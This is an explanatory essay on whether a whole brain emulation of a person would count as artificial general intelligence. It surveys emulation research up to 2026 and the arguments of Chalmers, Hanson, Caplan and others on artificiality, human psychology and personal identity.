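# Is an Uploaded Human Mind an Artificial General Intelligence?

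## What an upload is and how close anyone is to making one

An upload is a computer program that reproduces the working of one particular human brain closely enough to think and act as that person would. The proposed technique, called whole brain emulation, is to scan a brain, model its parts, and run the model on a computer. Nobody has done this for a human, or even for a mouse. Writers on the subject disagree about how to classify an upload. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means an artificial system with roughly human breadth of ability, though exact definitions differ. An upload would run on a computer and do the mental work that a person does, so it looks like AGI. But its memories, skills and character would be those of a human being who acquired them by growing up and living.

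Suppose a company scans the brain of a 40-year-old accountant of average ability and runs the resulting model on its servers. The program can close the books at the end of the year. It remembers the accountant's first job and her sister's wedding, loses patience with the same clients, and knows as little chemistry as she did. It is a machine doing what only people used to do, but all its abilities came from her.

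### Scanning, modelling and running a brain

*Whole Brain Emulation* (Sandberg and Bostrom, 2008), a roadmap from Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, is still the standard description of the procedure. It divides the procedure into three capabilities: scanning a brain, interpreting the scan to build a software model, and simulating that model.

Scanning at the necessary resolution destroys the brain. Technicians fix the dead tissue chemically, cut it into sections tens of nanometres thick, and image every section under an electron microscope. They need that resolution because the thinnest axons, the fibres that carry a neuron's output, can be 50 nanometres across or less. Even a perfect wiring diagram leaves out a good deal, such as how strongly one neuron drives another. *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) therefore includes a stage before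 the slicing, in which researchers record the neurons' activity while the animal is still alive.

Software then lines up the images, traces each neuron through the stack and marks the synapses, where one neuron passes signals to another. Human proofreaders correct its mistakes. The resulting wiring diagram is called a connectome. Modellers then write an equation for every neuron and synapse. In the simplest models, a neuron adds up its inputs and fires when the total crosses a threshold, while more detailed models track the flow of ions through channels in the cell's membrane. Where recordings of neural activity exist, the modellers adjust the equations until the model's activity matches them.

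Running the model means computing what each neuron does at each moment, given what the neurons connected to it have just done. The accountant's upload would also need a simulated or robotic body, since a brain with no input and no way to act could not do accounting.

Sandberg and Bostrom argue that the builders need only a list of the brain's parts and the local rules by which those parts affect one another. Higher abilities, such as the accountant's arithmetic, should follow without anyone understanding how they work. This depends on what Sandberg and Bostrom call scale separation, meaning that there is some level of detail below which a summary is enough. Computers have such a level, which is why an emulator for an old games console can ignore the electric currents in the console's chips, but turbulent fluids don't. They concede that whole brain emulation is infeasible if brains resemble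 turbulence in this respect. In an informal poll at their 2007 workshop, most of the experts put the necessary level somewhere between networks of spiking neurons and the concentrations of chemicals inside cells. Eighteen years later, Zanichelli and colleagues still listed the question of which level is necessary as unresolved.

### Emulating a brain and imitating a person

A program could act like the accountant without working like her brain. Sandberg and Bostrom reserve the word "emulation" for a program that does both. In their strict definition, the brain has an internal state $x(t)$ that changes with inputs $I$ by a rule $f$, so that $x(t+1) = f(I, x(t))$, and its output is a function of that state, $O(t) = g(x(t))$. The program has its own state $X(t)$, rule $F$ and output function $G$. It simulates the brain if, from a matching start and with the same inputs, its outputs stay within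 some tolerance of the brain's. It emulates the brain if, in addition, $F = f$ after a one-to-one relabelling of the program's states, so that the outputs agree because the inner steps do.

Taken literally, the definition is too strict for brains. Brains very plausibly contain chaotic dynamics, in which a tiny initial difference between two copies grows until they no longer resemble each other. Sandberg and Bostrom therefore suggest a looser standard, that the model's errors should be smaller than the noise already present in the brain. Under this standard, the upload might order a different lunch on a given day from the one the accountant would have ordered, as long as it is one she could well have chosen.

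Zanichelli and colleagues illustrate the difference with a language model trained on someone's diary. The model may capture the writer's style and opinions very well. But if asked about a childhood memory that the diary never mentions, it will most likely invent something plausible, whereas an emulation would retrieve the memory or report that there is none. They explain that a diary contains far too little information to determine the state of the writer's brain. Twenty years of the accountant's emails would also contain too little, so a chatbot trained on them is not an upload, even if it imitates the accountant very well. In the Allen Institute's *How far are we from a human brain simulation*, Max Schons, who led the 2025 report, calls large language models "brain simulators" in a sense, but he reserves "emulation" for replicating the architecture that gave rise to the behaviour.

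Uploads also differ from de novo AGI, which people design or train without copying any brain. Today's large language models are attempts at de novo AGI. They learn from the writing of enormous numbers of people. Although the terms "neurons" and "networks" are used for both, their architecture is fundamentally different from a brain's, according to *State of Brain Emulation 2025 at a glance* (2025), a summary that accompanies the report.

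Neuromorphic AI is closer to biology. Its engineers build new systems on principles taken from brains, such as the way neurons signal or learn. Sandberg and Bostrom expect emulation research to help this work before any emulation is finished, because partial results about brains would already be useful for pattern recognition and AI. A neuromorphic system might process information much as a human cortex does, but it isn't a copy of any particular person, so it would lack the accountant's memories of last summer.

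### The origin of the term AGI

Mark Gubrud, a researcher at the University of Maryland, used the phrase "artificial general intelligence" as early as 1997, in *Nanotechnology and International Security*, a paper about how new technology could set off arms races. He meant AI systems that are at least as complex and as fast as a human brain, can acquire general knowledge and reason with it, and can take over from people in "essentially any phase of industrial or military operations". Such systems could be modelled on the human brain but did not have to be, and they did not have to be conscious, as long as they could replace human brains in tasks ranging from running a mine to planning a battle. The phrase caught on independently of Gubrud's paper. In *Who coined the term “AGI”?*, Goertzel recalls looking for a book title around 2002, having decided that "Real AI" was too controversial. Shane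 Legg, an AI researcher who had worked for him, proposed "Artificial General Intelligence", which became the title. Goertzel learned of Gubrud's earlier use only some years after adopting the term.

The term's history makes an upload an awkward case. Gubrud's definition explicitly allows for machines modelled on the human brain, and the accountant's upload could certainly replace a human brain in an accounts office. But Gubrud does not discuss copies of a particular person's brain, which differ from machines modelled on the human brain in general. He was concerned with machines that would take over from people, whereas an upload that took over the accountant's job would still be using her skills.

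### Brain emulation in late 2026

Zanichelli and colleagues surveyed work on the roundworm, larval zebrafish, fruit fly, mouse and human, and found meaningful progress toward whole-brain emulation only in the small animals. They estimate that fewer than 500 people worldwide work directly on the problem. None of the existing brain models they scored did well on all ten dimensions. Recording neural activity is a bottleneck even in tiny animals. Nobody has yet recorded more than 90 percent of any animal's neurons simultaneously at single-neuron resolution. The nearest attempts cover about 80 percent of a larval zebrafish's brain and about half of the roundworm's 302 neurons.

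The largest piece of human brain that anyone has imaged finely enough to see synapses is about one cubic millimetre of temporal cortex, or 0.00007 percent of the whole. Researchers identified roughly 16,000 cells in it and had fully proofread 104 of them. Images of an entire human brain would fill 2 to 2.8 zettabytes (a zettabyte is a billion terabytes).

Cost is harder to judge because it is falling. The same survey estimates that reconstructing one neuron cost about 16,500 dollars for the original worm connectome and roughly 100 dollars in recent zebrafish projects. At 100 dollars each, reconstructing the 86 billion neurons of a human brain would cost 8.6 trillion dollars, and mammalian neurons are larger and more intricate than a fish larva's. Schons, in *Building Brains on a Computer*, cites a 2023 Wellcome Trust estimate that reconstructing the 70 million neurons of a mouse brain would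 cost 200 to 300 million dollars for imaging, plus 7 to 21 billion for human proofreading. In 2025, however, Zanichelli and colleagues reported that newer AI tools had reduced the cost of proofreading to about that of imaging. If that holds for a whole mouse brain, it would eliminate most of the cost in the Wellcome Trust estimate.

The best-known recent attempt to run a brain, rather than just map one, used a model of a fruit fly's brain. In March 2026 the startup Eon Systems announced that it had connected an emulated fly brain to a simulated body. In the announcement, as Futurism quoted it, the company attributed the fly's behaviour to the emulated brain's own circuit dynamics. *How the Eon Team Produced a Virtual Embodied Fly* (2026), the company's technical account, makes much more modest claims. The brain model has about 140,000 simple threshold neurons and roughly 50 million synaptic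 connections, and most of the components come from earlier published work by other groups. Every 15 milliseconds the software passes signals from the body's senses to the brain model and commands back to the body. In the company's video the fly follows taste cues toward food, stops to groom when virtual dust builds up on it, then walks on and eats.

The brain model is responsible for only part of this behavior. The walking comes from separate controllers that engineers had trained to imitate real flies. The brain model steers those controllers through a handful of descending neurons, the cells that carry commands out of the brain. A real fly has more than a thousand of them. Eon's team chose by hand how strongly each signal should affect the body. Simulated vision feeds into the model but barely influences what the fly does, and Eon Systems calls that activity somewhat "decorative". Learning,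 hormonal change and internal states such as hunger are largely missing, and an upload of the accountant with the same gaps could not learn a new tax rule.

*The digital sphinx* (Brunton, Abe and colleagues, August 2026) shows that a simulated fly can walk realistically without a model of a fly's brain. The researchers took the connectome of the roundworm, which has no legs, and fed it signals from a simulated fly body through random connections. They then trained an artificial neural network to turn the activity of the worm's motor neurons into leg movements. The result walked very much like a real fly. They point out that a randomly wired network would have worked equally well, since all the learning took place in the trained interface. They wrote the paper as a warning about virtual animals that some people call "emulations" or "uploads", and they link to the Eon announcement as their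 example. Eon's fly is better supported than the worm-fly hybrid, because its brain and body belong to the same species and biologists have independent evidence of what the descending neurons do. But in both cases the gait comes from a component trained to copy flies, so it is poor evidence that the brain model is right. Evidence that the model responds to sugar or dust through the correct neurons counts for more.

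Brain maps are also improving. On 3 September 2026, Berg, Beckett and colleagues (2026) published *Sexual dimorphism in the complete Drosophila male central nervous system connectome*, which covers the male fly's brain and its nerve cord, the insect counterpart of a spinal cord. Eon's model has no nerve cord, so a map like this could replace some of the guesswork about how the brain controls the legs. The map contains more than 166,000 neurons and 125 million synaptic connections, making it the largest brain map to date by number of neurons, according to *A connectomics milestone* (Januszewski and Jain, 2026). A human brain has about half a million times as many neurons, and Januszewski and Jain, whose team at Google Research worked on the fly map, describe modelling a human brain as "out of reach". They list a proofread zebrafish brain and part of a mouse brain as upcoming projects.

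### Assuming that the upload works

The accountant's upload is therefore hypothetical, and the work of 2026 gives no reason to expect it soon. Asking what kind of thing it would be requires assuming that the engineering succeeds and that the upload behaves as the accountant would have.

Sandberg and Bostrom offer a more precise scale of success. A "species generic" emulation would show the full range of human behaviour and learning without being anyone in particular. An "individual" emulation would resemble one person's brain more than any other and keep most of that person's memories and skills. At the next level, a "person emulation" could fill a particular social role, such as a job. In the limiting case, it would pass a personalised Turing test, meaning that people who knew the accountant well could not tell whether an answer came from her or from the program. Her upload passes because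 it reproduces the workings of her brain, so it would also act as she would in untested situations and learn new things at about the rate she did.

That is an assumption about behaviour and the mechanism behind it. Sandberg and Bostrom treat consciousness and personal identity as separate criteria and choose not to examine them. A reader can accept that the upload does the accountant's job exactly as she would have done it and still doubt that it has a mind.

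## The view that an upload is an AGI

Anyone who grants that the accountant's upload works has a short argument for calling it an AGI:

1. Human intelligence is general.
2. The upload has the intelligence of the human being whose brain the company scanned.
3. The upload is a manufactured, non-biological system.
4. A manufactured, non-biological system with general intelligence is an artificial general intelligence.

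It follows that the upload is an AGI. The first premise is nearly true by definition, since human beings are the standard example of general intelligence, though a single accountant may fall short of some definitions of AGI. If intelligence is a matter of what a system can do, the second follows from the assumption that the upload behaves as the accountant would. The third describes how the company made the upload and what it runs on.

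The fourth premise is the most disputable because it leaves out that all the upload's skills are the accountant's. Ordinary speech partly supports the premise. People call factory-made vanillin artificial even though it is the same molecule as vanillin from a vanilla pod. But nobody calls a recording of a singer artificial singing, even though a machine produces the sound.

### The emulation argument

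The philosopher David Chalmers gave a more careful argument from brain emulation to AI in *The Singularity* (2010), where he asked whether machines might design ever more intelligent machines until they far surpassed people. He defined "AI" as artificial intelligence at least as intelligent as an average human, which is roughly what other writers call AGI. "AI+" is more intelligent than the most intelligent human, and "AI++" is as far beyond that human as the human is beyond a mouse. The accountant has average ability, so her upload just meets the definition of AI, which, read strictly, would exclude an upload of someone slightly less intelligent.

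His argument that AI is coming has three premises and a conclusion:

- The human brain is a machine.
- People will have the capacity to emulate this machine before long.
- If they emulate it, there will be AI.
- So there will be AI before long, unless something stops people from using that capacity.

"Before long" means within centuries. The things that might stop people include disasters, lack of interest and deliberate prevention.

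The first premise comes from biology. Every organ appears to be a complex system whose parts obey laws, and Chalmers sees no reason to think the brain is an exception. But the philosopher J. R. Lucas argued in 1961 that humans are more sophisticated than any machine, for reasons related to Gödel's theorem, a result about the limits of formal proof. A dualist might object instead that something non-physical controls the brain. Chalmers has some sympathy for dualism about consciousness, but he finds little evidence for non-physical processes that affect behaviour in ways nobody could emulate. He doesn't consider the matter entirely settled.

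Chalmers supports the second premise by arguing that people can simulate physical processes as closely as they like, and that a close enough simulation of a machine's physics will emulate the machine. Hubert Dreyfus and Roger Penrose denied that any computational machine could emulate human thought. Chalmers replies that an AI need not be computational. Penrose, for instance, thinks the brain relies on quantum processes that follow no algorithm, and in that case engineers could build an artificial system that relies on them too. This reply defends the prediction that there will be AI but not the possibility of uploading, because an upload is a computer program. If Penrose is right, the company might be able to build the accountant an artificial brain but could not upload her. Dreyfus's objection is less of a threat to uploading, because he allows that the brain may work by processes like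 those in artificial neural networks, which computers already run.

The third premise assumes that an emulation reproduces the approximate patterns of a person's behaviour, and that anything that reproduces those patterns is AI. The first claim is true by Chalmers's definition of emulation. John Searle and Ned Block object to the second, because such a system might behave intelligently without having a mind. Chalmers thinks they are wrong, but he avoids the dispute here by stipulating a purely behavioural measure of intelligence, which counts only a system's physical outputs, including those it would produce in other circumstances. He uses this measure because systems with apparently superintelligent outputs would transform the world whether or not they were conscious.

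If we assume that the accountant's upload works, the first two premises hold in her case. That leaves the third, and the objections to it that Chalmers considers all concern whether an emulation would be intelligent. He doesn't consider the objection that it would be intelligent but not artificial, and he gives no argument that it would be artificial. He only lists emulation alongside direct programming, machine learning and artificial evolution as a possible way of attaining AI.

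### What counts as artificial

Chalmers discusses the word "artificial" when he turns to people with improved brains. Drugs, genetic changes, surgery or implants might one day make some people more intelligent than anyone alive now, and he writes that it is "not obvious that enhanced brains should count as AI or AI+". Some of these people would be wholly biological, while others would have electronic parts. All of them would count as human, at least in the near term, so in one sense their intelligence would not be greater than human. He stipulates that the baseline for human intelligence stays at current standards, and that any system with non-biological parts in its cognitive system counts as artificial.

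He needed this stipulation to keep his larger prediction simple. He predicted that AI+ would arrive and then lead to AI++. Without the stipulation, if the first beings able to design a superintelligence were people with brain implants, someone could object that no artificial intelligence had appeared, even though events had gone much as he predicted. His examples are brain implants and "technologically extended minds", meaning people whose tools have become part of how they think. He doesn't mention uploads at this point.

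Chalmers's stipulation is easy to extend to uploads, though. If one non-biological part is enough to make a thinker artificial, then the accountant's upload, which has no biological parts, is artificial too. But the stipulation also covers people who were never uploaded. If the accountant instead got an implant that helped her remember figures, her cognitive system would have a non-biological part, and her intelligence is at least average, so by Chalmers's definitions she would be an AI. If her spreadsheets have become part of her mind, she is an AI even without the implant. Few people would accept the stipulation as an account of what "artificial intelligence" means, and Chalmers doesn't offer it as one. Someone who doubts that the upload is artificial can therefore reject the stipulation without answering any argument of his.

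In *The Singularity: A Reply* (2012), which answers 26 commentaries on his original paper, Chalmers doesn't return to the stipulation but still takes it for granted that an emulation would be AI. His original paper had also argued that people should be able to produce human-level intelligence because evolution had done so. After commentators raised doubts about complexity and luck in evolution, he made that argument secondary and emulation his primary argument for AI. He adds that "brute force" emulation could produce human-level AI before anyone had much theoretical understanding of it.

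The reply also makes the behavioural measure of intelligence look less important. The neuroscientist Susan Greenfield had suggested that intelligence requires understanding as well as information processing. Chalmers answers that his argument still holds if intelligence simply is understanding, since emulation gives reason to expect human-level understanding too. A follower of Searle would dispute that, but it gives Chalmers a position on the upload's intelligence that doesn't depend on the stipulation. He has no comparable position on whether the upload is artificial.

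A passing remark in Chalmers's reply even counts against extending the stipulation, since it implies that not being carbon-based isn't enough to make a mind artificial. The physicist Frank Tipler had argued that the laws of physics require artificial intelligence to exist near the end of the universe, because no carbon-based life could survive then. Chalmers points out that a "non-artificial but non-carbon-based intelligence" would presumably do just as well. He gives no example, but a silicon creature that had evolved naturally would fit the description.

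Being produced by people is also not enough to make a mind artificial. In 2010 Chalmers described biological reproduction as the currently standard method of creating human-level intelligence, but people don't call babies artificial. The short argument avoids both counterexamples by requiring that an artificial mind be both manufactured and non-biological. The upload meets both requirements, so it is a much better candidate for the word "artificial" than the accountant with an implant.

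In a footnote to the reply, Chalmers explains that he now writes of intelligent "systems" instead of "machines" to allow for an intelligence explosion among enhanced humans. He could use the same word to include uploads without calling them machines. His forecast depends on whether some system can design a more intelligent one, and calling the accountant's upload "artificial" would not change its ability to do that.

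Chalmers does, however, have a name for the group that includes uploads. He uses "human-based AI" for AI+ that people reach by emulating or enhancing human beings, and "non-human-based AI" for AI+ that they reach by designing non-human systems. Every human-based system is "either an extended human or an emulation of a human". He expects these systems to inherit the basic values of their human sources, and recommends developing them first if possible.

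In this usage, something can be both human and AI. Enhanced people count as human in the near term, and those with implants also count as artificial. So showing that the accountant's upload is human in some sense would not refute the view that it is an AGI, unless a critic also showed that nothing can be both.

### Paths to AGI

Many other writers connect brain emulation with AGI, often by calling it a path, route or avenue. A path to AGI can be a way of making one, in which case the finished upload is an AGI, or a way of getting help to make one. In the second case, scientists might learn from uploads how intelligence works, or uploaded engineers might do the research, and the AGI would be something else that they built afterwards. To tell which sense a writer means, it helps to ask whether the world would have an AGI if all research stopped on the day the accountant's upload started work.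 It would in the first sense but not in the second.

Chalmers clearly thinks that AI would exist on that day, since his third premise requires no further step. In his view, emulation would help in reaching AI+ but wouldn't be enough. Making an accurate copy more accurate doesn't make it more intelligent, just as, in his comparison, better sex doesn't guarantee genius babies. People would have to do something more, such as modifying the emulations or putting large clusters of them to work on the problem.

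The economist Robin Hanson, who calls uploads "ems", also counts them as AI. In MIT IDE's *Q&A With Robin Hanson* (2016), an interview about his book *The Age of Em*, he suggests that the next transformation on the scale of farming or industry may come from "artificial intelligence in the form of whole-brain emulations". He also calls emulation a standard route to human-level AI, which could mean only that it leads to such AI, but he then says his book describes the world in which ems are the first cheap AI of that level.

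Hanson is interested in how ems, or uploads, would affect work. Traditional machines differ so much from people that machines can be better at many jobs and people at many others. Ems are so similar to people that if they are much better at any jobs, they are probably better at nearly all of them. Hanson counts ems as AI despite their resemblance to people, and that resemblance is why he expects them to put every human out of work.

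Eth (2017), in *The Technological Landscape Affecting Artificial General Intelligence*, defines whole brain emulation as "AGI built by emulating a particular human brain" and treats it as one of three main types of AGI, alongside the de novo and neuromorphic types. He also hopes that uploads of intelligent and ethical people would help to create de novo AGI safely.

The reference site AISafety.info is less consistent. The word "other" in the title of its article *Will whole brain emulation arrive before other forms of AGI?* implies that an emulation is a form of AGI. Yet after discussing when emulation might become possible, the writers add that "we also don't know when AGI will arrive", as though that were a separate event. Like Sandberg and Bostrom, they expect emulation research to lead first to neuromorphic (brain-like) AI, much as someone in 1900 with a mostly working mechanical bird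 could have adapted it into an aeroplane. In that case the AGI would be neuromorphic, and emulation research would only have helped to produce it.

Rathi (2022), in *Approaches to Artificial General Intelligence*, also uses the idea in both ways. At one point Rathi says people could use an artificial brain "to power" an AGI, which makes the brain sound like a component. Later, anyone who achieves human brain emulation is "thus achieving AGI". Rathi's own requirements make this second claim doubtful, because they exclude undesirable human features such as emotional biases and false memories, and rule out an AGI changing its primary goal. The accountant's upload would misremember things as she did, and it might decide to give up accounting. Rathi acknowledges this difficulty, listing the "full freedom of the human mind" as a drawback of emulation. By these standards, engineers would have to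 alter a faithful upload to make it the kind of AGI Rathi wants.

*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a survey published by the research organisation RAND in April 2026, is less clear. It describes emulation as an "alternative pathway to AGI" that doesn't depend on advances in machine learning, which leaves open whether the upload itself would be an AGI. The survey's definition of AGI makes it more likely that the upload would qualify, because it covers systems that can do most economically valuable work at or above human level, regardless of how they came to exist or what they run on. An upload of one accountant might not be able to do most of that work, but being a copy of a person would not disqualify it.

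However, the survey's wording is weak evidence, because large language models did most of the drafting, while human researchers directed, checked and revised the text. A phrase like "alternative pathway" is better evidence of how people commonly talk about emulation than of a considered view about what an upload is.

Researchers who work on AGI have treated emulation as part of their subject. In December 2013, the *Journal of Artificial General Intelligence* published a special issue, *Brain Emulation and Connectomics*, subtitled "a Convergence of Neuroscience and Artificial General Intelligence". The title of the editors' introduction, Koene and Deca's *Whole Brain Emulation seeks to Implement a Mind and its General Intelligence* (2014), attributes general intelligence to the mind that the emulation implements, so they see emulation as more than a research tool. The title leaves open whether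 that intelligence would be artificial, or would be human intelligence running on a computer. Another article in the issue, on personhood law, has "Artificial Intelligences and Emulated Human Entities" in its title, which suggests that these are two different groups.

The usage is common, but most of these writers adopt it without defending it. They are asking when machines will match people, how that will affect wages or how dangerous it will be, and for those questions it is convenient to group together everything on a computer that can do a person's work. The grouping is less convenient for other purposes. The philosophy paper *Everything and More* begins by noting that people have proposed emulation as the most promising avenue to human-level AI, to superintelligence and even to immortality. Emulation could make the accountant immortal only if the upload were, in some sense, still her.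 If she had paid for the scan in that hope, she would expect to wake up as herself and might be surprised to be called an AI.

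## The views that an upload is a human mind or a class of its own

The accountant would have good reason to be surprised. The company's engineers built a scanner, a software model and some servers, but they didn't decide how she checks a ledger, what she wants from her career or what she remembers of her sister's wedding. Some writers therefore treat an upload as a human mind in a new medium. Others treat uploads and AIs as two kinds of digital mind, a term for any mind that runs on a computer.

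In the Scientific American interview *When Simulations Replace Reality*, Hanson compares brain emulation to running old software on a new computer through an emulator. A programmer can write the emulator without knowing how the software works. Someone who writes an emulator for a 1980s spreadsheet program hasn't written the spreadsheet program. In the same way, the company wrote the program that runs the accountant's mind, but her way of reasoning came from her genes, her schooling and forty years of life.

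The absence of a designer isn't enough to make a mind human, though, because a large language model's reasoning also came out of training and wasn't designed step by step. A stronger argument for calling an upload human is that the engineers copied a working human mind.

### Descendants of human minds

The neuroscientist Randal Koene (2006) contrasted two imagined societies after 1,000 years of development. One had added only "entirely artificial descendants created by human minds", while the other included "descendants of human minds". He called it an open question whether the two would differ significantly. In his account, whole brain emulation is distinctive because intelligence in the new substrate starts out as the minds of recognisable individuals.

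Koene distinguishes the two sorts of descendant by what they start from, not by their materials, since both could run on the same computers. He leaves open whether the starting point would still matter after a millennium. The human-mind view is therefore most convincing on the day the accountant's upload starts work, and it gets weaker the more the upload, or whatever develops from it, changes in ways that no person could.

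He also presents emulation as a kind of medicine. Some prostheses are generic, like a wooden leg of standard length, and others are fitted to a particular patient, like a dental implant. Experience changes the brain, as comparisons of musicians with non-musicians have shown, so a musician who needed a new motor cortex would need one that matched her own. An upload is the extreme case, in which a fitted copy replaces the entire brain. If the accountant had a stroke and surgeons replaced the damaged tissue with a fitted device, few people would say that an AI had taken over her job. Replacing the whole brain is a much bigger step, and Koene accepts that any such procedure would have to deal with personal identity and self-awareness. He adds that emulating animals could test the technology but could not give adequate feedback about subjective experience.

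Hanson (2016), in *The Age of Em*, relies on the human-mind view more heavily than anyone, even though he classes ems as AI. The book's website describes an em as having "a robot brain, but recognizably human". Hanson assumes that an em has the mental habits and style of the person it came from, and that brains are too complex and poorly understood for anyone to reorganise an em usefully, beyond a limited set of tweaks. These assumptions let him forecast ems' behaviour using ordinary economics, sociology and psychology. He expects ems to become inflexible with experience and to retire within a few centuries of subjective time. He also expects them to go on wanting sex and lasting romantic partners, although they don't need sex to reproduce. Nobody would use evidence about human couples to make a similar forecast for a de novo AGI.

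Hanson's forecasts can't confirm the human-mind view, since there are no ems to check them against. But they do show how the view can be used to predict an upload's reactions from those of the original person. To guess whether the accountant's upload would resent working through Christmas, it would be sensible to ask how the accountant felt about it.

### Caplan's objection

The economist Bryan Caplan, a colleague of Hanson's, reviewed the book on Econlib in June 2016 and complained that Hanson "only pretends to dodge philosophy of mind". Hanson says he is setting aside questions such as whether ems are conscious, but Caplan thinks he has implicitly answered them by assuming that ems are just as human as his readers. Caplan points out that the book has very little about the lives of biological humans in the age of em. Hanson also invites readers to take an interest in their "descendants",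 meaning ems, while Caplan takes the word to mean biological people and believes almost everyone else would too. He says a truly agnostic author would have split the book evenly between ems and biological humans.

Hanson replied in the Overcoming Bias post *Caplan on Age of Em* that these were complaints about language and emphasis. He said he used the usual words for people because he was applying the human and social sciences to ems, and that a book that kept replacing "people" with "machines that act like humans" and a philosophical disclaimer would be hard to read. He also said that very little happens to biological humans in his scenario, so giving them equal space would have meant a very short book. Caplan answered on Econlib that he wasn't asking for awkward language. He argued that biological humans in Hanson's scenario become extremely rich and live in leisure almost overnight, which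 should affect how many children they have, how they compete for status, and their politics and religion. Caplan argued that ignoring these effects makes sense only if ems are conscious.

Caplan may well be right about what Hanson privately believes, but the number of pages Hanson spends on ems is weak evidence for it. An economist might write mostly about ems because they do nearly all the work. More importantly, Hanson's method doesn't need the assumption. His forecasts require ems to behave as people would, and they could do that whether or not they felt anything.

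Caplan's other main objection directly challenges the method. Hanson expects employers to copy only a tiny, hand-picked group of people. Caplan asked why they wouldn't choose the most "robot-like" ones, humble workaholics with hardly any personal life. In a summary of his criticisms on Econlib, he wrote that ems would therefore differ only modestly from other AIs in practice, and that it was "silly" to talk about ems' love lives. He estimated that if he was right about who would be copied and how employers would treat the ems, at least 90 percent of the details in Hanson's book were wrong.

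Hanson first answered that workers have always varied a good deal. Men in the United States, France and Germany worked 68 to 75 hours a week between about 1820 and 1850, and people today can still understand them by analogy with themselves. He then challenged Caplan to check five random pages. Caplan picked 23 quotations from them and lowered his estimate to 80 percent. In the Overcoming Bias post *Caplan Audits Age of Em*, Hanson set four of the quotations aside and counted 12 real disagreements among the other 19, or 63 percent. Half of the 12 arose because Caplan took ems to be literally robot-like. He thought, for example, that they would never disagree with one another and would have no personality "in a human sense". Hanson replied that the most productive people he knew were nothing like that, and asked Caplan to name some who were.

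In July, Caplan (2016) said more mildly that a large majority of ems would probably be slaves in effect, with "little human personality". But his argument depends on ems having a lot of human personality. Employers could get docile ems by copying docile people only if emulation preserved temperament, and a docile person with no hobbies still has a human psychology. Caplan also expects owners to motivate ems with life-or-death incentives and threats of "horrible pain", which would work only if ems responded to danger and pain as people do. Caplan and Hanson disagree about which people employers would copy and whether the copies would be conscious, but both predict the copies' behaviour from human psychology.

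Employers could avoid this conclusion by editing the copies heavily enough. One reader of Caplan's review suggested keeping an em's intellect and removing its self-awareness. Hanson replied in the comments that nobody knows of a "self-awareness" part of the brain that could be removed while the rest kept working. If somebody found and removed one, the program might no longer have a human mind, but it would also no longer be an upload of the accountant.

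Caplan also predicts that most people wouldn't regard ems as human. In another Econlib post, he wrote that people would treat them worse than other mammals, more like characters in a video game. He points to episodes of *The Twilight Zone* in which attitudes change as soon as people discover that someone who looks human is machinery inside. Chalmers (2014) expects nearly the opposite. In *Mind Uploading*, an excerpt from his 2010 paper, he writes that once people have friends and relatives with partly uploaded brains who behave normally, few will seriously doubt that these friends and relatives are conscious. The two predictions are compatible because Caplan has in mind copies that an employer runs for labour, while Chalmers has in mind relatives whose brains have changed gradually. The accountant's sister and boss might react very differently to the same program, but their reactions wouldn't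 determine what it was.

### Three senses of "human"

Much of this dispute is hard to follow because "human" has at least three meanings. It can mean a living organism of the species *Homo sapiens*, with human cells and human parents. It can mean something with a human psychology, which remembers, reasons, tires and wants things as people do. It can also refer to a particular person, as when people ask whether an upload would still be the human being who was scanned, which is a question about personal identity.

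Belonging to the human species is different from having a human psychology. A human embryo belongs to the species but has no psychology yet. The accountant's upload isn't an organism, so it doesn't belong to the species. The human-mind view claims only that, if the emulation works, the upload has a human psychology, at least in its behaviour and the mechanism behind it.

An upload can have a human mind without being the same person as the original. Chalmers asks his readers to suppose that he has a twin, identical to him molecule for molecule. The twin would have the same conscious states, but if someone killed Chalmers and spared the twin, Chalmers would be dead. The twin would still have a human mind. Likewise, even if the accountant's upload is a new individual, it thinks exactly as she did and can have a human mind.

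Personal identity doesn't guarantee a human psychology either. Chalmers considers an upload whose owner improves it piece by piece until it has a wholly different cognitive architecture. If each stage is reasonably continuous in psychology with the one before, he thinks it reasonable to say that the original person has survived. If the accountant's upload improved itself in this way for a century, it might still be her, yet its thinking might be no more like a human's than a de novo AGI's is.

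### Whether the upload is still the accountant

The view that an upload is a human mind doesn't depend on whether the upload is the same person as the original. The dispute over survival matters here only because people easily confuse the two questions. Chalmers gives one argument on each side of that dispute.

The pessimistic argument begins with a scan that leaves the brain unharmed. The accountant goes home afterwards, and the upload starts running on a server. Intuitively, she keeps her house and friends because she is the accountant and the upload isn't. But if the upload isn't her when her brain survives, it is hard to see why destroying her brain would make the upload her.

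In the optimistic argument, surgeons replace a person's brain gradually, swapping 1 percent of it each month for silicon circuits that do the same job. No single operation seems likely to end her existence, so she should still exist after 100 months, when none of her biological brain is left. It would be odd if she died only because surgeons did the same thing in hours or minutes. In the limit, they replace the whole brain at once, which is what destructive uploading does.

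The arguments can't both be sound. Chalmers leans towards optimism but says he would hesitate before undergoing destructive uploading. Other philosophers are split. A 2009 survey that he cites asked 931 philosophers about a teletransporter that destroys a traveller and builds an exact duplicate from new matter. Thirty-eight percent accepted or leaned towards the view that the traveller survives, and 31 percent accepted or leaned towards the view that the traveller dies.

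In either argument, the upload thinks like the accountant, and the philosophers disagree about who it is. More science might change their answers. The physicist Adrian Kent compares personal identity with fatherhood in *Replication Ethics* (Kent, 2019). Before anyone knew about genes, people in some societies could reasonably hold that if a woman had had several partners, her child's father was the man who took on the role. DNA then supplied a further fact that many people care about. Kent suggests that a future theory of consciousness might similarly show that emulations typically aren't the people they came from, even when they seem functionally equivalent. That discovery would be evidence against the accountant's survival, but the upload's reasoning and temperament would still be just as much like hers.

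Asking the upload whether the accountant survived wouldn't help. *Practitioner forecasts of technological progress in biostasis* (2025) surveyed people who work on preserving the dead or dying for possible revival, and asked them whether emulation could count as genuine revival. One respondent pointed out that a faithful emulation of someone enthusiastic about surviving this way would, by definition, still be enthusiastic. So if the accountant believed before the scan that she would wake up on the server, the upload will say that she has, whether or not it's true.

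Objections about the computer platform threaten the human-mind view more than objections about personal identity do. Walker (2011), in *Personal Identity and Uploading*, separates the two kinds and argues that the identity problems are no harder than the ones philosophers already discuss for bodily transfer. Even if he is wrong, an upload that is a different person from the original would still have a human mind. But if no computer can be conscious, the upload may have no mind in the full sense, human or otherwise, although it would still behave like someone with a human psychology.

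### Uploads and AIs as two kinds of digital mind

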